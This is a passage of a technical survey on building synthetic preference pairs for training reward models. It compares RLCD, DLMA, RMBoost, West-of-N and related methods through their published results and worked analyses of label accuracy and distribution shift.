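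To measure the effect of the responses alone, one would compare the rescored pairs with ordinary RLAIF, since both use the same judge. Yang and colleagues do not report that comparison, but their other results allow a rough estimate. If GPT-4's preferences between policies follow the Bradley-Terry model, subtracting the log-odds of RLCD's two wins gives the log-odds of the missing comparison. For harmlessness with 7B data,

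$$\ln\frac{0.848}{0.152} - \ln\frac{0.860}{0.140} \approx -0.10$$

so the rescored pairs would win about 48% of comparisons with RLAIF. The other 7B estimates are 44% and 48% for the two helpfulness tests and 32% for outlines. With 30B data, all four lie between 49% and 56%.

When a judge supplied the labels, contrasting the responses apparently made little difference with 30B data and may have done some harm with 7B data. Nearly all of RLCD's advantage with the smaller model came from the labels. However, the estimates don't rule out that wider quality gaps between responses helped and distribution shift cancelled the benefit.

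Surprisingly, pairs with a larger quality gap did not help the 7B judge, probably because its errors were not random. Yang and colleagues suspect that a small model asked which reply is "less harmful" may lean towards the harmful one because it reacts to the word "harmful". If so, a stronger contrast would make the judge wrong more often. They also saw signs that LLaMA-7B favoured whichever reply came second.

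Yang and colleagues suggest that developers with a good judge do the reverse and make the two responses more alike than they would be by chance, to create harder training examples. They also suggest mixing constructed and judged labels. Judging requires fitting both responses in the model's context, which could be a disadvantage with long documents.

### When the "worse" response is no worse

A negative prompt does not always produce the worse response. In one sample pair from Yang and colleagues, a user wants to vandalise a mailbox. With the positive prompt, LLaMA-30B replied that there were lots of ways it could help, though it couldn't give specific advice. With the negative prompt, it told the user that the request was unethical and illegal. RLCD recorded the offer of help as the preferred response.

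Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, make this their main objection to RLCD. Sampling is random and models misread instructions, so the positive prompt can't guarantee a better reply. Their method, DLMA, generates pairs in the same way and then scores each pair using the probabilities that the model assigns to the finished responses. With $y_1$ from the positive prompt $p_+$ and $y_2$ from the negative prompt $p_-$, the score is

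$$R(x, y_1, y_2) = \log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x, p_+)}{\pi(y_1 \mid x, p_-)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x, p_+)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x, p_-)}$$

Liu and colleagues say that it is hard to explain directly why this works, and they derive it from an assumption about individual tokens. Rearranging the terms gives a simpler reading, in which $R$ is the logarithm of how many times more likely the two prompts were to produce these responses in this arrangement than with the responses swapped. A score of 3 means this arrangement was about 20 times more likely. A score near zero means that the prompts had no visible effect on this pair, so the constructed label carries almost no information.

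In the Gaussian model of label accuracy, where the prompts change only quality, $R$ equals $d\Delta/\sigma_G^2$, where $d$ is the signed quality gap, and would rank every pair correctly. Real prompts also change tone and length, which affect $R$ too, so the score's accuracy depends on how closely the two prompts match apart from the intended quality difference. RLCD's similarity rule therefore matters just as much for DLMA.

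People labelled 1,000 of the pairs that DLMA generated for prompts from a public safety dataset. The sign of $R$ agreed with them 79.4% of the time for Llama2-7B and 80.4% for Llama2-13B. The same two models reached only 56.8% and 60.6% when used as ordinary judges on these pairs, and Llama2-70B reached 66.2%. GPT-4 reached 87.4%, so a developer who can afford a strong judge has less need of the score. On response pairs that were already in the dataset, the sign of $R$ was right only 51.0% and 53.6% of the time for the two smaller models. The rearranged formula would predict this, since neither prompt had produced those responses.

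The size of the score also indicates how reliable the label is. GPT-4 preferred the positive prompt's response in 35% of pairs with scores from 0 to 10 and in 80% of those above 30. Ties may partly explain the 35% figure, but labels from low-scoring pairs are clearly unreliable.

Liu and colleagues used the score in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their version requires a larger margin between the two responses when $R$ is larger. It won 30% of comparisons against the same method without the score, lost 17% and tied the rest. The gain is modest, and it is unclear whether a reward model would benefit equally.

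### RMBoost's rewrites

RLCD generates its two responses independently, so they can differ in wording, order and choice of facts as well as in quality. RMBoost writes the second response with the first one in view. Shen and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. A language model writes a response to the prompt.
2. The developer chooses a label for the response still to come, "more preferred" or "less preferred".
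3. The model receives the first response, the chosen label and a list of aspects of quality. It picks a few aspects and rewrites the response to be better or worse on those.
4. Optionally, a judge compares the two responses, and the developer drops the pair if the verdict contradicts the label.

For the jumper, the first response might be "Blot the stain, rinse it in cold water, wash by hand with wool detergent and dry it flat". If the label is "less preferred" and the model picks accuracy and completeness, the rewrite might be "Blot the stain, rinse it in hot water and wash by hand with wool detergent". The rest of the text is the same, so the reward model has to detect one harmful word and a missing step.

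The first response could come from the policy, and then only the rewrite would be shifted from the policy's distribution. But in the main experiments, PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, wrote both responses, and the reward models were much smaller. The question-answering prompts also contained a human-written reference answer, so the data was synthetic only in the sense that no human labeled the preferences.

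The next table gives accuracy on human-labelled test pairs for reward models trained on entirely synthetic preference data. The three datasets cover question answering (QA Feedback), general instructions (Ultra Feedback) and summaries of Reddit posts (TLDR).

| Reward model | Method | QA Feedback, % | Ultra Feedback, % | TLDR, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Nano-1 | RLAIF | 56.25 | 62.89 | 68.75 |
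| | RLCD | 60.16 | 73.44 | 70.70 |
| | RMBoost | 61.33 | 74.61 | 71.48 |
| Gemini-Nano-2 | RLAIF | 59.38 | 75.00 | 71.48 |
| | RLCD | 61.33 | 79.69 | 73.83 |
| | RMBoost | 60.55 | 79.30 | 73.44 |
| PaLM 2-XXS | RLAIF | 57.81 | 75.26 | 63.28 |
| | RLCD | 60.94 | 78.13 | 67.67 |
| | RMBoost | 64.06 | 78.13 | 66.80 |

RLCD and RMBoost both beat RLAIF in all nine cases, by 1 to 12 points. This is better evidence for constructed labels than the LLaMA experiments gave, because the judge was a much stronger model. Neither constructed method is clearly better than the other, as RMBoost is ahead in four cases, behind in four and level in one. On a fourth reward model, Gemma 2B, RMBoost led by 0.1 points on Ultra Feedback and 1.2 on TLDR.

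Differences this small may be due to chance. Of the 27 accuracies in the table, 25 are multiples of 1/256, which suggests that each may rest on only 256 test pairs, even though the test sets are much larger. If so, the standard error is about 3 points. Human-labelled training pairs gave higher accuracy than any synthetic method in all nine cases. Shen and colleagues point out that the human training data probably resembles the human test data more closely than the synthetic data does.

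A better generator also helps. When Shen and colleagues used GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 to write the RMBoost pairs, accuracy rose by 1 to 3 points on question answering and summarization.

They also tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them, using Gemini-Nano-1 and, apparently, a mixture of human and synthetic pairs. Replacing the detailed aspects with a plain request for a "good" or "bad" response lowered accuracy from 67.97% to 63.67% on question answering, from 90.23% to 88.28% on Ultra Feedback and from 77.34% to 75.78% on summaries. Human pairs alone had also reached 63.67% on question answering, so without the aspects the synthetic pairs did not improve accuracy there.

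Another variant used the human-written answer from the fine-tuning data as the preferred response and had the model write only a worse one. It beat the standard version on two of the three datasets. It also skips one round of generation, but the preferred response is further from what the policy would write.

Skipping the judge's check lowered scores by about half a point on question answering and about one point on UltraFeedback, and made no difference on summaries. These effects are small for a filter that discarded about a quarter of the pairs, possibly because the judge also removed good pairs by mistake. Suppose 90% of the constructed labels are right, the judge is right on 80% of pairs, and their errors are independent. The judge would then disagree with the labels on 26% of pairs, close to the reported share. Dropping those pairs would raise label accuracy from 90% to about 97%, but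 69% of the dropped pairs would have had correct labels. Many of these would be the close pairs that are most useful for training.

The same filter dropped fewer than 5% of RLCD's pairs. Shen and colleagues attribute this to RLCD changing only one aspect at a time, but the RLCD prompts they used for question answering listed three. A simpler explanation is that PaLM 2-L wrote obviously bad answers when told to write bad ones. LLaMA-30B had reached a label accuracy of only 0.74 on helpfulness with contrasting prompts. With stronger generators, pairs that are too easy may be a bigger problem for RLCD than wrong labels.

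RMBoost uses about 30% more tokens than RLCD because its second prompt includes the first response and its outputs are longer. At April 2024 prices, generating the question-answering pairs cost about $41 with GPT-4 and less than $2 with GPT-3.5. Filtering requires an extra call to a judge for every pair.

### Other ways of fixing the label

Besides contrasting prompts and rewrites, several other methods let a developer know the label in advance. ALMoST (2023) uses a difference in ability between two models, Self-Taught Evaluators (2024) changes the question, and CLAIR (2024), short for Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions, uses small corrections by a stronger model. A developer can also damage a good text with a simple program instead of a language model. The table shows what each method might produce for the jumper question.

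| Method | What fixes the label | What shifts | Preferred response | Other response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMoST | Which model wrote the response | Any response that the policy did not write | "Blot the stain, rinse in cold water, hand-wash with wool detergent and dry flat." | "Wine is a red stain. Wash the wool with a good wash." |
| Self-Taught Evaluators | Which question the response answers | Mainly the other response | "Blot the stain, rinse in cold water and hand-wash with wool detergent." | "Soak it in hot water with oxygen bleach, then machine-wash." (Advice for a cotton shirt) |
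| CLAIR | Which response is the revision | The preferred response | "Blot the stain, then rinse it in cold water." | "Blot the stain, then rinse it in hot water." |
| Rule-based corruption | Which text the program damaged | The damaged text, and often the original too | "Blot the stain with a clean cloth, then rinse it in cold water." | "Blot the stain with a" |

Shen and colleagues describe ALMoST as labelling the stronger model's response as preferred. This label is right on average but can be wrong for a particular question, since a weak model can also give good advice on treating a wine stain, for example. The larger problem is that the two models have recognisable styles. If one is GPT-4 and the other LLaMA-7B, a reward model can score well on such pairs by learning to detect GPT-4's phrasing, which is of little use for ranking two answers from the same policy.

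Answering an altered question avoids much of this, because the same capable model can write both responses. The advice about the cotton shirt is fluent, well organised and correct for cotton, so a reward model can't reject it on style and has to check whether it fits the question. The label fails if the alteration is too small, since advice about a wool cardigan would be just as good for the jumper. If the alteration is too large, the mismatch is obvious, and a competent policy rarely makes such mistakes. RLCD uses a similar method to make story outlines less relevant, with a negative prompt that begins an outline "on a slightly different topic".

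CLAIR keeps the most on-policy text in the pair. As *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova and Kochmar, 2026) describes it, the target model writes the losing response, and a stronger model edits that response as little as possible to produce the winning one. The reward model is therefore trained on the policy's real mistakes alongside their corrections. If the original was already good, however, the stronger model may only rephrase it, and the rephrased version is still labeled the winner.

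Minimal edits serve the same purpose as RLCD's similarity rule. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the differences between two responses into material ones, such as factual errors, and immaterial ones, such as length and decorative formatting. A pair with fewer immaterial differences gives a reward model fewer shortcuts to learn.

Petukhova and Kochmar adapted minimal revision for an AI tutor that responds to pupils' mistakes in mathematics. They first tried language models as judges, but GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro each agreed with human preferences on only 58% to 66% of 337 pairs, and on 67% when combined. Discussions among the human annotators had produced a ranked list of what makes a good reply, including locating the mistake and guiding the pupil without giving away the answer. For each flawed reply in an existing collection, a language model wrote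 four versions that each improved one respect and a fifth that improved all four. The fifth counted as preferred to the original and to each partial improvement. For good replies, the model wrote versions that were worse in one respect.

Pairing the full improvement with a partial one gives pairs that are closer in quality, without asking a judge to compare them. A reward model with half a billion parameters, trained on the synthetic pairs alone, reached 69% accuracy on a human preference test. The judges were far larger but did no better, assuming their pairs were about as hard. The original replies came from people and several chatbots, so the experiment tests the labels rather than how closely the data match any one policy's outputs.

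Rule-based corruption usually takes the least effort and produces the least realistic pairs. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (Haque, Islam and Karray, 2026) uses ordinary text as the preferred response and creates the rejected one by cutting that text off halfway, shuffling its sentences or replacing it with text from another example. For the jumper question, the replacement might be a recipe for banana bread. The labels are almost always right, but none of these pairs sets sound advice against plausible bad advice.

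Haque and colleagues used PPO to train language models of 70 to 410 million parameters on the resulting rewards. Average reward rose significantly in 3 of 15 set-ups and fell significantly in one. These scores came from reward models trained on the same synthetic pairs, so even the three gains are weak evidence of better text. Haque and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic pairs may limit how well the reward model discriminates. The corruptions resemble some failures of very small models, which lose coherence and stop in odd places, but current chatbots rarely stop mid-sentence.

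Deliberate errors can be much more realistic in code. A developer can take a working function, change one comparison from "less than" to "less than or equal to", and run the function's tests on both versions. If only the original passes, the developer can label the pair correctly without a judge, and the damaged version looks like a mistake that a good policy could make.

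## Building pairs by selecting among the policy's own responses

A developer can also widen the quality gap by sampling many responses to the ordinary prompt and pairing the best with the worst, without using contrasting prompts or edits. Two replies about the wine-stained jumper might both recommend blotting and cold water. Among 64 replies, one probably also covers detergent and drying, and another may well suggest hot water.

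### The West-of-N algorithm

Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, use such pairs to train reward models. The name combines "best-of-N" and "worst-of-N", and the method has five steps:

1. Train a base preference model on existing pairs, which can be human-labelled or synthetic.
2. For each new prompt, sample N responses from the policy.
3. Use the base model to find the best and the worst response, and record the best as preferred.
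4. Optionally, drop pairs whose label the base model is unsure of, or whose responses are unlikely under the policy.
5. Train a new reward model on the original pairs and the new ones together.

This is a form of self-training, in which an earlier model's predictions serve as labels for a later one. West-of-N still relies on the base model as a judge, but the base model only has to identify the best and worst responses correctly. With N = 2 and no filter, the method reduces to labelling ordinary pairs of responses sampled in the same way.

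In the main experiments, the base model compares two responses directly, which tends to be more accurate than scoring them separately. The new reward model still has to score each response separately because reinforcement learning needs those scores. Comparing every pair among 64 responses would take 2,016 comparisons, so Pace and colleagues run a knockout tournament that takes 94. It starts with 32 random matches, after which winners meet winners and losers meet losers.

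### How far selection shifts the responses

Although both responses are on-policy, West-of-N pairs are still shifted, because extreme responses appear far more often than in ordinary sampling.

To measure the shift, let $u$ be the share of the policy's responses that the base model ranks below a given response. In ordinary sampling, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of N responses has rank $u$ only if the other N − 1 all rank lower, so selection multiplies a response's probability by $N u^{N-1}$. This factor never exceeds N. Averaging its logarithm over the selected responses gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence of best-of-N sampling from the policy:

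$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{best}} \,\|\, \pi) = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

At N = 64 this is about 3.2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so a selected response is typically about 24 times as likely under selection as under the policy. By symmetry, the same holds for the worst response.

The formula is exact only if the N samples are all different. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is in general an upper bound. If a policy has only two possible outputs, both equally likely, the divergence can't exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, however large N is. Long answers rarely repeat word for word, so the formula is usually close for them, but it can be far too high for short answers to questions like "What is the capital of France?"

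The shift is much larger when measured in the other direction. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of $N - 1 - \log N$ on the divergence of the policy from best-of-N sampling, or about 59 nats at N = 64. The divergence is large because best-of-N sampling almost never selects ordinary responses. A response of median rank is about $7 \times 10^{-18}$ times as likely to be selected by best-of-64 sampling as to be drawn in a single sample from the policy.

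The reward model therefore trains on the policy's own vocabulary, format and typical mistakes, but on almost none of the middling answers it will constantly have to score during reinforcement learning. It also never trains on pairs of good answers, although best-of-N sampling depends on comparing them.

### What selection does to label accuracy

In the Gaussian model of label accuracy, a judge whose error is as large as the spread in quality ($\sigma_D = \sigma_G$) is right on 75% of pairs of responses sampled the same way. The same judge is right much more often if it pairs the responses it scores highest and lowest in a larger sample. The table gives approximate results, with the quality gap in units of $\sigma_G$.

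| N | Divergence, nats | Average true quality gap | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.96 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 3.3 | above 0.99 |

Most of the improvement in accuracy comes by N = 16. However, selecting by the judge's scores favors responses that the judge overrates as well as responses that are good. On average, a fraction $\sigma_G^2/(\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_D^2)$ of the gap in the judge's scores reflects a real difference in quality, for any N. When $\sigma_G = \sigma_D$, half of the gap is error on average.

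If that error is random, it does little harm. But suppose it comes entirely from a preference for long answers. At N = 64, the preferred response would be better by 3.3 units on average, and its greater length would add another 3.3 units to its lead in the judge's scores. Nearly every label would be correct, but the new reward model would still learn to reward length as strongly as the judge did.

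Pace and colleagues offer a theoretical guarantee, Theorem 4.1. Let $P_\theta$ be the base model's predicted probability that one response beats another, and $P^*$ the true probability. Assume that the two differ by at most $\epsilon$ for every prompt and every pair of responses. If $(y_+, y_-)$ is the pair with the highest predicted probability, then for any other pair $(y, y')$

$$P^*(y_+ \succ y_-) \;\ge\; P_\theta(y_+ \succ y_-) - \epsilon \;\ge\; P_\theta(y \succ y') - \epsilon \;\ge\; P^*(y \succ y') - 2\epsilon$$

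If the true preference is certain for some pair, the last expression equals $1 - 2\epsilon$ for that pair, so the selected label is correct with at least that probability. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the guarantee is 90%. The proof assumes the best pair is selected from all possible responses, which N samples approximate only as N grows.

The assumption of uniform error is very strong. A base model can be right on 70% of test pairs and still be badly wrong about a few strange responses, and a single such pair makes $\epsilon$ large. At $\epsilon = 0.25$ the guarantee is no better than chance. Selection picks the pair with the highest predicted probability, so it tends to pick pairs on which the base model is overconfident, and a larger N makes this more likely.

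The theorem also needs some pair with a nearly certain winner. If all 64 replies correctly name Paris, there is no such pair, and the selected "best" and "worst" differ only in wording. In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept training a strong 3-billion-parameter reward model on the highest- and lowest-scored responses from each group that a policy generated, using the reward model's own scores as labels. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks was 76.0% before, and 76.0% or 76.1% afterwards, depending on the policy. Accuracy on JudgeBench's difficult pairs fell from 69.2% to 67.7%. Wang and colleagues attribute these results to pairs in which both responses are correct or both are wrong, because training still forces their scores apart and the reward model learns superficial differences.

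Their own method, SAVE, also learns from the reward model's scores. It estimates the average score for each prompt, ignores responses that score close to that average and pushes the scores of the rest further from it. Average accuracy rose to 76.7% with one policy and 77.3% with the other. SAVE changes the loss as well as the selection, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from dropping ambiguous responses. The benchmarks also don't consist of the policy's responses, so they might not reflect an improvement in ranking those.

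### Results on Reddit summaries

Pace and colleagues ran their most detailed experiments on Reddit TL;DR, a summarisation dataset with 64,000 human-labelled pairs. The policy and the reward models were all versions of the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL. They trained the base model on half of the human pairs and used the prompts from the other half to generate West-of-N pairs, with N = 64. They then trained the final reward model on equal parts human and West-of-N pairs.

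The first test measured each reward model's accuracy on held-out human-labelled pairs, whose responses did not come from the policy. In the second, each reward model chose the best of 64 responses from the starting policy, and a separate preference model, the Autorater, compared the chosen response with a single response from the same policy. The second test is closer to how developers use a reward model. The next table shows how the choice of pairs affected the results of both tests.

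| Pairs added to half the human data | Accuracy on human-labelled pairs, % | Best-of-64 win rate, % |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 70.9 | 85.2 |
| Two ordinary samples (plain self-training) | 70.2 | 85.0 |
| Best-of-64 against a random response | 69.5 | 87.0 |
| West-of-N | 72.5 | 90.4 |

Plain self-training used the policy's responses but made the reward model slightly worse on both tests, so on-policy responses alone did not help when the base model labeled ordinary pairs. Only West-of-N improved results on both tests.

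The win rates are based on around 1,000 prompts, so each has a standard error of about one percentage point. The base model's win rate also varies, from 85.2% here to 86.1% in some of the other comparisons. The small drop from plain self-training could therefore be chance, as could much of the gain from using a random response as the loser, but West-of-N's lead of about 5 points is too large to be chance. Even if the reward model agreed perfectly with the Autorater, the win rate could not reach 100%, because a single response from the policy is sometimes better than the best of 64 others. Beirami and colleagues derive a ceiling of N/(N + 1), which is 98.5% here.

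With GPT-4 as a second rater, the improvement over the base model was smaller, from 72.8% to 75.0%. That matters because the Autorater was trained on the same kind of human labels as the base model and may share its biases. After reinforcement learning, the policy trained with West-of-N beat the starting policy in 85.1% of the Autorater's comparisons, compared with 82.2% for the policy trained with the base model.

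Adding the other half of the human labels instead of West-of-N pairs gave an accuracy of 71.6% and a best-of-64 win rate of 89.7%. West-of-N was at least as useful as the same number of new human labels on this dataset. On Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data, the two methods performed about equally well. Helpfulness accuracy rose from 65.5% to 66.7% with West-of-N and to 66.1% with the extra human labels. Harmlessness accuracy rose from 70.2% to 72.3% with either method.

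West-of-N helped better base models more. On Reddit TL;DR, it added 0.8 points of accuracy to a base model trained on RLCD pairs, 1.3 to one trained on RLAIF pairs and 1.6 to the one trained on human pairs. This limits the method's use as a replacement for human labels.

### Label quality and response distribution

Pace and colleagues attribute West-of-N's gains to both cleaner labels and on-policy responses. The evidence for cleaner labels is stronger, because plain self-training also uses the policy's own responses, but it doesn't widen the quality gap within each pair, and it didn't clearly help.

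Label accuracy doesn't fully explain these results, however. In the Gaussian model with equal spreads, the best of 64 responses beats a random one about 90% of the time, so its labels should be much more accurate than the 75% for two ordinary samples. Yet the reward model trained on these pairs had the lowest accuracy of the four. Perhaps, because the random response is often quite good, the model learned to penalise features that good summaries share. Pace and colleagues did not test this, and the differences are only a point or so, so they may not need an explanation.

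No experiment isolates the benefit of on-policy responses. Human-labelled pairs differ from West-of-N pairs in who labelled them, how large the quality gap is and which models wrote the responses. RLCD and RLAIF pairs also differ from West-of-N pairs in several ways, so the off-policy responses that Pace and colleagues criticise in RLCD may not explain why it did worse. A cleaner test would use the same base model to pick the best and worst of 64 responses from a different language model, and match the quality gaps to those of West-of-N. Any remaining difference would come mainly from the distribution of the responses.

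The pairwise base model is another possible source of the gain. It was right on 72.5% of the human-labelled test pairs, the same accuracy as the final reward model, whereas the pointwise version, which scores each response separately, reached 70.9%. West-of-N may work partly by transferring the pairwise model's higher accuracy to a model that can be used for reinforcement learning. Pace and colleagues found that a pairwise base model led to larger gains than a pointwise one.

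### Larger samples and the two filters

As N rose from 2 to 64, GPT-4 agreed with more of the labels and the final reward model improved. The selected responses also became less likely under the policy, though they remained orders of magnitude more likely than those in the human-labelled data. Up to N = 64, Pace and colleagues saw no sign that the base model's mistakes had begun to dominate, but they expect them to eventually. They suggest training several base models and dropping pairs on which the models disagree.

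*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested best-against-worst pairs in DPO, where the pairs train the policy directly. Raising the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200 gave no consistent improvement, and the performance of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell. Replacing the worst response with one about two standard deviations below the mean score worked better, and the worst of five random samples was a convenient substitute for that response. Training loss was lowest on the best-against-worst pairs, which Xiao and colleagues read as a possible sign of overfitting. A reward model might tolerate very bad examples better than a policy does, so this result justifies testing a less extreme rejected response in West-of-N but doesn't prove that one is needed.

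Pace and colleagues tested two filters on the finished pairs. One, a confidence filter, keeps the pairs with the highest predicted probability $P_\theta(y_+ \succ y_-)$, which removes prompts where even the best and worst responses are nearly tied. It improved accuracy and the best-of-64 win rate. Earlier work on summarisation found that a similar filter on human-labelled pairs made the reward model worse. Pace and colleagues suggest that the smaller dataset may have caused this, and that a human label on a close pair is still informative, while a base model's label is mostly a guess.

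A filter can also be too strict. In *GRAM-R$^2$* (2025), a reward model repeatedly trained on its own confident labels did best when each round kept 500,000 examples. Keeping 300,000 discarded too much information, and keeping 700,000 let in too many wrong labels.

The likelihood filter adds the log-probabilities of the two responses under the policy and drops the pairs with the lowest totals. Removing some of these pairs improved the best-of-64 choices, but accuracy on the human-labelled pairs rose less than with the confidence filter. One would expect these results if the filter keeps the training data closer to the policy's usual responses. The filter probably also removes long responses, because each additional token lowers the total, so developers who use it should check how it changes response length.

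### Repeating the procedure after reinforcement learning

Once reinforcement learning has changed the policy, its responses no longer match those in the first set of West-of-N pairs. Pace and colleagues therefore sampled new responses from the updated policy, used the first West-of-N model to pick the best and the worst, and trained another reward model on these new pairs.

| Reward model | Accuracy on human-labelled pairs, % | Best-of-64 win rate, Autorater, % | Best-of-64 win rate, GPT-4, % |
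|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70.9 | 86.1 | 72.8 |
| First round | 72.5 | 90.4 | 75.0 |
| Second round | 71.5 | 91.2 | 80.8 |

The second round lowered the reward model's accuracy on the human-labelled pairs by a point but improved its choices among the policy's responses. The improvement was small when judged by the Autorater and almost 6 points when judged by GPT-4. The likely reason for both changes is that the new pairs contain more of the strong responses that the reward model has to tell apart, and fewer of the kinds found in the older human data. A developer who looked only at the human-labelled pairs would have rejected the reward model that was better for best-of-N sampling.

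Two rounds are too few to show whether the improvement would continue. The process adds no new human judgements, so the base model's confident errors can pass from one round to the next. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) also raises the concern that self-training in general strengthens what a reward model already does well but may not correct the mistakes that appear when the policy moves to unfamiliar responses.

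## Putting label errors and shifted responses into one measure of error

A developer needs a common unit to compare wrong labels with shifted responses. In the RMBoost paper, Shen and colleagues propose measuring both by how much more often a labelled pair appears in the training data than it would in perfect data.

### Imperfect data as reweighted perfect data

In this analysis, perfect data consists of responses that the language model samples with its ordinary prompt, with labels that follow people's true preferences. For a prompt $x$, responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a label $l$ for the preferred one, the probability in perfect data is

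$$\Pr{}^*(x, y_1, y_2, l) = \Pr(x)\,\Pr(y_1 \mid x)\,\Pr(y_2 \mid x)\,\Pr{}^*(l \mid x, y_1, y_2)$$

The first factor is how often the prompt occurs, and the next two are the probabilities of sampling each response. The last is the probability that people would label this pair $l$.

A real recipe produces the same labelled pair with some other probability $q$. Multiplying and dividing by $\Pr^*$ turns the average loss $L$ under the recipe into a weighted average under perfect data:

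$$\sum q\,L = \sum \Pr{}^*\,\beta\,L, \qquad \beta = \frac{q(x, y_1, y_2, l)}{\Pr^*(x, y_1, y_2, l)}$$

Training on the recipe's data is therefore equivalent to training on perfect data with each example's loss multiplied by $\beta$. An example with $\beta = 3$ counts three times as much as it should. If $\beta$ is 1 everywhere, the recipe introduces no bias. Because $\beta$ averages 1 over perfect data, giving some examples too much weight always means giving others too little.

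### β for a judge's labels

In RLAIF both responses come from ordinary sampling, so their probabilities cancel. Let $\tilde{l}$ be the recorded label and $Q(\tilde{l} \mid l)$ the probability that the judge records it when the true label is $l$. Then

$$\beta^{\text{RLAIF}} = \frac{\sum_l \Pr^*(l \mid x, y_1, y_2)\,Q(\tilde{l} \mid l)}{\Pr^*(\tilde{l} \mid x, y_1, y_2)}$$

Suppose only 2% of people would prefer a reply that recommends washing a wool jumper in hot water, and the judge flips 20% of labels. The judge then labels that reply as preferred with probability $0.02 \times 0.8 + 0.98 \times 0.2 = 0.212$, so $\beta$ is $0.212/0.02$, or 10.6. For the correct label, $\beta$ is $0.788/0.98$, or about 0.80.

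Shen and colleagues point out that $\beta$ grows very large as the true probability of the recorded label approaches zero, but they overstate the problem when they conclude that RLAIF optimises a very biased objective. If only 0.2% of people preferred hot water, $\beta$ would be about 101, but only because its denominator is small. The wrong label's share of the data would be 20.1%, slightly less than in the original example. The example also applies the same flip rate to every pair, although judges make fewer mistakes when the winner is obvious. With a flip rate of 2% on the original pair, $\beta$ for the wrong label falls to 1.96.

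The size of $\beta$ also doesn't indicate how much harm an error does. With the 20% flip rate, the labels still favour cold water 79% of the time. The best-fitting score difference shrinks from 3.9 to 1.3, but the ranking is still right. In another example, people prefer the shorter of two replies 60% of the time. The judge picks the longer reply in 30% of the cases where the shorter one should win, and never makes the opposite mistake. The labels then favour the longer reply 58% of the time, so the reward model learns the wrong ranking, even though the two values of $\beta$ are only 0.70 and 1.45.

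### β for contrasting prompts and rewrites

Let $I_+$ and $I_-$ be RLCD's positive and negative prompts, and let $\Pr(l)$ be the share of examples to which the recipe assigns label $l$, normally one half. If the label says that $y_1$ is preferred,

$$\beta^{\text{RLCD}} = \frac{\Pr(l)\,\Pr(y_1 \mid x, I_+)\,\Pr(y_2 \mid x, I_-)}{\Pr(y_1 \mid x)\,\Pr(y_2 \mid x)\,\Pr^*(l \mid x, y_1, y_2)}$$

In RMBoost only the second response comes from an altered distribution. With $I$ for the editing instruction,

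$$\beta^{\text{RMBoost}} = \frac{\Pr(l)\,\Pr(y_2 \mid x, y_1, l, I)}{\Pr(y_2 \mid x)\,\Pr^*(l \mid x, y_1, y_2)}$$

Shen and colleagues then cancel the two label terms, $\Pr(l)$ and $\Pr^*(l \mid x, y_1, y_2)$. The remaining terms compare a response's probability under the altered prompt with its probability under the ordinary one.

For long responses this ratio is rarely near 1, because small differences in token probability compound. If each of 100 tokens is about 5% more likely under the editing prompt (0.05 nats), the ratio for the whole response is $e^{100 \times 0.05} = e^5$, or about 148. A reader would probably not notice anything unusual about such a response.

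Light rewrites give far more extreme ratios. Suppose that a 100-token reply has an average negative log-probability of 0.5 nats per token under the ordinary prompt, and that producing it by copying another reply with one word changed lowers the average to 0.05. The difference over the whole reply is 45 nats, which gives a ratio of about $3 \times 10^{19}$. Yet the rewrite could be an ordinary reply for the policy. The ratio is so large because two independent samples almost never share nearly all their words. A reward model scores each response separately, so this resemblance is not a problem in itself. For rewrites, $\beta$ can therefore measure copying more than any departure from the policy's usual output.

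### What a median near 1 can show

Shen and colleagues plotted $\beta$ for RMBoost and RLCD, using Gemini-Nano-1 as the reward model. RMBoost's values had a median closer to 1 and a wider range. The researchers interpret the median as a sign that RMBoost's data is more like real data, and the range as a sign that its responses are more diverse. But by their derivation, values further from 1 mean more bias, so the wider range counts against RMBoost.

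The median of $\beta$ gives little information about the values on either side of it. Suppose that $\beta$ is 1 for 60% of perfect data, 0 for 39% and 40 for the remaining 1%. The average over perfect data is 1, as it must be, and the median is 1 over both perfect data and the recipe's data. Yet 39% of perfect data is missing from the recipe's data, and 40% of the recipe's data consists of pairs that should make up 1%.

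A median near 1 is more plausible for an average per token than for whole responses, given how much text a rewrite copies. If the plotted values are averages per token, 1.05 compounds to about 130 over 100 tokens. The plot also leaves out RLAIF, so it can't show whether constructed pairs have less overall bias than judged ones.

### The label term that does not cancel

Shen and colleagues justify the cancellation by adding a flipped copy of each example, with the two responses swapped and the label changed to match. Half of all labels then favour the first response. They infer that both $\Pr(l)$ and $\Pr^*(l \mid x, y_1, y_2)$ become uniform.

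That is true of only the first term. The second term is the probability of a label for one particular pair, and swapping the order of the responses doesn't change which one people prefer. If 98% of people prefer the cold-water reply when it comes first, the same share will prefer it when it comes second.

Keeping the label term and regrouping gives a formula that covers every recipe:

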